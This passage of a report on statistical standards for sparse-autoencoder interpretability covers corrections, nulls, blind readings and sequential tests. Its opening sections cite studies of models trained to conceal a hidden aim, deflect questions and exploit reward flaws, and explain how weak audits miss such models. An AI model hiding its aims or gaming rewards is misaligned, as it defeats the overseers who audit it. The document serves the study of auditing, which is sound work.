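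The study of concealment shows why a strict correction isn't enough. Its 43 latents all passed a Bonferroni test, but a comparison with the base model showed that some reflected existing language patterns that the deceptive training had only amplified. The difference also appeared only when the analysis covered the model's responses, not whole conversations. A follow-up, *When Are Concealment Features Learned*, compared versions of the model from different stages of training. The latents associated with deflecting questions appeared only after the stage that used adversarial questioning. Training the model to exploit flaws in its reward system alone did not produce them. These latents are therefore better evidence that the model learned to deflect questions than that it has the aim it is hiding.

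### False alarms and missed latents

A false alarm can delay the release of a harmless model, or lead developers to retrain it against a latent unrelated to deception. If false alarms are frequent, people will start to ignore real warnings. A missed latent can lead a company to release a model with a hidden aim and tell the public that it examined the model's internals and found nothing.

These costs are usually unequal, so an auditor shouldn't need strong evidence before looking further. Let C_a be the cost of following up a false alarm and C_m the cost of missing a real problem. Following up is worthwhile when the probability that the problem is real exceeds

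C_a / (C_a + C_m)

If missing a problem is 999 times as bad as a wasted investigation, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of a problem exceeds 0.1%. Announcing that a model is deceptive needs a separate threshold, because a false announcement does much more harm than a wasted investigation.

A strict correction for multiple tests reduces false alarms but also misses more real effects. Suppose that a latent is more active on deceptive prompts, with a Cohen's d of 0.5, and that an auditor has 100 deceptive and 100 honest prompts. A single test at the 5% level would detect the difference 97% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 latents, the chance falls to about 14%. It rises to 65% with 200 prompts of each kind and to 99% with 400. More prompts of the same kinds won't help as much if the latent responds only to one rare form of deception. Without the correction,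 however, about 1,200 meaningless latents would pass.

A company that wanted a clean audit could easily get a result of "no significant latents" by using few prompts and the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and its statistics would still be defensible. The result is reassuring only if the same procedure reliably finds problems in models known to have them.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the SAE test detected one of 12 known quirks, or 8%, with a false positive rate of about 5%. A negative result from this test is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no such quirk. If an auditor initially put the chance of a quirk at 10%, a negative result should lower that estimate only to 9.7%.

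## What a report of a token effect should contain

Readers can tell how little that negative result means only because Szablewski and colleagues published the test's detection rate along with its false positive rate. If a report says only that a latent represents deception, readers can't tell whether the researchers examined one latent or 131,072, what they compared the pattern with, or whether anyone changed the latent to see what happened.

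### Existing proposals

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a four-step protocol for anyone who claims that standard measures show a new type of SAE learning meaningful latents:

1. Train the three baselines (frozen decoder, frozen encoder and soft-frozen decoder) on the same data with the same settings.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and all three baselines on every measure that supports the claim.
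3. Repeat with several random starting points where feasible.
4. Read the differences measure by measure, without a single verdict of pass or fail.

The second step is the most useful because it would show all three baselines side by side, which the paper's abstract does not. The protocol is practical for a group already training SAEs. At the paper's rate of 12 hours per SAE on one GPU, training three baselines from three starting points each would take 108 hours. But the protocol tests whole dictionaries, and a dictionary that beats its baselines can still contain meaningless latents.

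For individual claims, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the behaviour and inputs under study, the uncertainty, the nulls, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. It notes that several nulls, such as shuffled labels or a random rotation of the activations, need no retraining.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section dedicated to these assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details,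 which were unlikely to show one. Their audit of ten papers is better evidence because they searched the main text. It also found no dedicated sections, though six papers discussed some assumptions.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how strictly one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal.

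In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers develop guidelines together on a public platform. Their draft list includes null baselines, random instead of hand-picked examples, and a check that latents recur across training runs. They cite MIAME as a precedent, a 2001 standard for the minimum information a report of a gene-activity experiment should contain.

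A precedent for a checklist does not show that checklists change what researchers do. In genomics, the spread of a faster program that shuffles genes influenced researchers more than published criticism of gene shuffling did, so the defaults in popular software may matter more than advice.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A researcher who says a latent is worth a look should not need the evidence of one who says it causes a behaviour.

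| Claim | What the report should contain |
|---|---|
| "This latent is worth a look" | How the researcher found it, and roughly how many latents, layers, token sets and prompts they searched |
| "The pattern is unlikely to be chance" | Exact counts for the search, the null and why it fits, the effect size, and a corrected p-value |
| "The label describes when the latent is active" | A test on new text, and a blind reading mixed with random latents or directions |
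| "Changing the latent changes the output" | An intervention at several strengths, with baselines of equal size |
| "The model does this because of that latent" | Removal of the latent on prompts where the behaviour occurs, a prediction made beforehand, and the alternatives still open |

Each claim normally also needs the evidence in the rows above it, but someone claiming only that a latent changes the output doesn't need a label. The nulls, corrections, separate data and interventions come from published proposals. The five-step grading is this report's synthesis. It extends a three-level scheme used by Joshi and colleagues, which separates association, intervention and what would have happened on a particular prompt. This report also adds the full account of the search, because browsing produces coincidences, and the blind reading, because readers found themes in BERT's random directions.

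A report of a token effect should describe the full search, including every choice that could have produced a more striking result, such as the token position, the scale of an inserted vector or the steering strength. It should also justify its choice of null in a sentence, because comparison with a random direction can show that tokens stand out but not that training produced the effect.

A report of a corrected result should present the false discovery rate as an average, because any single list of discoveries may contain a higher share of false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which treats the average as a limit on one list. An accurate version would be "we selected 129 latents with a method that aims for an average of at most 10% false positives".

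Using one set of data to find an effect and another to measure it prevents the search from confirming its own results. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the researchers chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions on 1,755 others. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a three-way split, with 60% of the text for training SAEs, 20% for working out what each latent responds to, and 20% for interventions.

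That study also shows why a causal claim needs more than a good null. The researchers matched each latent in four small dictionaries to the next token most over-represented where the latent was active. They required the token to be more than four times as common there as elsewhere, and none of the 16 null latents they tried met this requirement. They then removed the 150 strongest latents from each dictionary, one at a time. They counted a removal as support for a causal claim if it worsened the prediction of the matched token significantly more than it worsened other predictions.

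Of the 405 latents that could be compared with controls, 45% passed the causal test, versus 0.5% of control latents with similar activity but different matched tokens. The association was therefore informative, but the test gave no causal support for more than half of the latents that had exceeded the null.

Some of those failures may be due to the test's low sensitivity. To check this, the researchers ran the test on directions calculated from the model's gradient to affect the token in question. In the two dictionaries for the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so a negative result there means little. In the other two, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the chosen latents passed. A report that an intervention had no effect should always include a positive control like this one.

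Reports of interventions also need to name the measure of output. Lan and colleagues give an invented audit in which a study of a medical model measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". Several components look important by that measure but have no effect on the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent". The opposite error is also possible, since a large change in a logit may not change what the model writes. A report can give both the probability and the logit difference by adding one column.

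The strongest claim in the table concerns what would have happened without the latent. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a specified change on one prompt, because a researcher can run the prompt with and without the latent. It is harder to show that subtracting a decoder direction is the right way to remove the latent, or that the model's own unit is this latent rather than an equivalent set of others, given the non-identifiability described earlier. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the removal and hide a real contribution. It is therefore usually better to write "Removing the latent stopped the behaviour on 40 of 50 new prompts" than to write that the behaviour happened because of the latent.

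### An invented blind reading

In an invented example, a researcher picks ten latents from a search and generates ten random directions with the same activation density. They format all 20 dashboard pages identically, shuffle them, and ask a reader who doesn't know which is which to write down a pattern or "none" for each page. The reader finds a pattern in seven of the chosen latents and three of the random directions.

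If the reader was equally likely to see a pattern on either kind of page, the ten pages with patterns would be a random selection from the 20. The chance that at least seven of them belong to chosen latents is

[C(10,7)·C(10,3) + C(10,8)·C(10,2) + C(10,9)·C(10,1) + C(10,10)·C(10,0)] / C(20,10) = 16,526 / 184,756

or 0.089. Suppose the researcher repeats the study with 50 new pages of each kind and gets the same proportions.

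| | 10 of each | 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in chosen latents | 7 (70%) | 35 (70%) |
| Patterns in random directions | 3 (30%) | 15 (30%) |
| One-sided exact p-value | 0.089 | 0.00006 |
| Difference, with approximate 95% interval | 40 points (−3 to 67) | 40 points (21 to 55) |
| Chance of p < 0.05 if the true rates are 70% and 30% | 42% | 99% |

The effect size is the same in both columns. The smaller study had less than a 50% chance of detecting this difference, so its p-value of 0.089 is a poor reason to conclude that the latents are meaningless.

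Even the larger study gives little evidence about any one latent. If readers find patterns in 30% of meaningless pages, the estimated false discovery rate among the 35 chosen latents with patterns is 30/70, or 43%. The p-value of 0.00006 is evidence that the chosen latents as a group are more readable than random directions, and a researcher who used it to defend a particular label would be misreporting it.

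The calculation also assumes that the pages are independent, which is false if several of the chosen latents respond to the same word. If only one person reads the pages, the result doesn't show how other readers would judge them. Having two or three people read each page would address this, provided the researcher still counts each page only once in the calculation.

### Stopping early

Adding ten more pages and testing again after a p-value of 0.089 raises the false positive rate. Running a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises it from 5% to about 14%.

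Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts a statistical method that allows any number of looks at the data. It applies to interventions with a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of normal behaviour that a change restores. For a sample size n fixed in advance, the true average lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured average with probability at least 1 − δ. To permit a look after every intervention, the simplest version replaces δ with

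δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any interval misses the true average is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 interventions, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

A second version recovers most of that loss. For each possible average m, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. If the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values of m quickly.

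Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task, disrupting the model's behaviour and then restoring groups of attention heads. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with the simpler version. Betting needed 102 prompts to establish that 13 heads restore at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and the simpler version needed 1,875.

Searching many latents widens the margin only a little. Dividing δ by 24,576 raises the simple version's margin at 2,000 prompts from 0.070 to 0.086. Most of the compute goes to running the model 49 million times.

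The simple version would also work for the blind reading, with one chosen latent and one random direction in each pair. It would need about 183 pairs to establish a 40-point difference, whereas 50 were ample in the fixed design. Betting should need fewer than 183, but a researcher who can choose the number of pages beforehand and keep to it has little reason to read extra pages to keep that number flexible.

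Asiaee also supplies a four-item checklist. A report should state the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and the score. It should give an interval that remains valid under repeated looks, disclose any adaptive sampling, and either correct for a search or warn that the intervals are optimistic. The first item matters most, because a certified score can't be interpreted without knowing the strength of the intervention. In an experiment on an image classifier, a reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee notes that the method only estimates a chosen score reliably and can't show that the score captures the mechanism.

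### Objections to significance tests

Exploratory labels stay on public pages, where later readers can mistake them for findings. Some researchers will still object that exploration should be free of reporting standards. Bloom and Lin took this view of their own early work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its standard. However, the first row of the table requires only a sentence about the search. Others object that standards are premature, and Lan and colleagues respond by proposing drafts that anyone can revise.

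Exploration can also continue after a failed test. *HiPACE* (2026) studies feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover. Its preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, opposite in direction to the researchers' prediction. They traced the problem to the sizes of the compared concept families, developed a new measure on one part of the data, and froze the procedure before scoring the rest. The paper reports both the failure and the new test.

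Large samples do make trivial effects significant. Suppose someone divides a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens into halves and the weights are independent. A difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the halves gives a p-value of about 0.0000004. For latent 20156, whose negative tokens suggest a standard deviation of about 0.08, that difference is 0.0016 logits, or 0.16% in a token's odds per unit of activation. No correction for multiple tests removes such a result, so the researcher has to set a minimum effect beforehand. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* includes a similar case from simulated physics. A test for missing quantities reacted to small calibration errors when it required only significance, but not when the imbalance also had to exceed the noise.

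Researchers can game a threshold, but they can also game any alternative by choosing a convenient null or effect measure. Fixing the choices in advance helps. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) fixed a threshold, two controls and three comparisons before measuring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) appended outcomes to its registered decision rules without editing the rules, and marked later analyses as post hoc. An auditor can still choose a test too weak to find anything, so a negative result also needs a detection rate. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their disclosures could become boilerplate, and leave it to reviewers to judge whether they have.

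Effect sizes and Bayesian probabilities, which some would use instead of p-values, don't remove the need to account for a search. Effect sizes belong in every report, but the best of 24,576 meaningless latents can have a Cohen's d of 0.5. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours Bayesian methods partly because they can represent several explanations that fit equally well, but the prior still has to account for the search. Suppose ten of 131,072 latents are about deception, and a certain token pattern appears for 80% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A search will find the pattern in about 8 deception latents and 131 others, so a latent with the pattern has a 6% chance of being about deception. A researcher who started from even odds would calculate 99.9%. A Bayesian analysis states the prior more openly, but nobody knows how many deception latents a dictionary contains. Reporting the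 p-value and effect size lets readers apply their own prior.

### What a dashboard could display

If software defaults shape practice, the dashboard is a good place for some of this information. The easiest addition is each latent's rank against random directions. A site could draw 10,000 random directions for a model, multiply them by the unembedding matrix, and store a few statistics for each, such as the largest centred weight. For Gemma-2-9B, the matrix product takes about nine trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The site could reuse the same directions for every dictionary with the same number of dimensions, at any layer, if it rescaled the decoder directions to a common length.

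A report should give an effect size alongside the rank. Latent 20156, the "dashboard" latent, would almost certainly rank first against 10,000 random directions, but so would about 13 meaningless latents in a dictionary of its size. Its largest weight is more informative. If its negative tokens are noise, the weight for "Dashboard" is about 28 standard deviations above the average, while the largest weight of a random direction is typically 4.6 above. Latent 84955, whose top tokens look like those of a random direction, would rank somewhere in the middle.

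A high rank would still not separate detecting a word from promoting it in the early layers of models like Gemma 2, so the page could state whether the model uses one matrix for input and output. It could also show:

- the number of tokens and separate documents on which the latent was active, beside the activation density;
- examples from the whole range of activation;
- what the labelling model saw before it wrote the label;
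- the label's score on new text beside the scores of labels for random directions;
- the measured effect of removing the latent, or the words "not tested".

Most of these items need only data that the site already has or can compute once per dictionary. Intervening on every latent would take far more compute, but a site could run interventions on request and keep the results, including null results.
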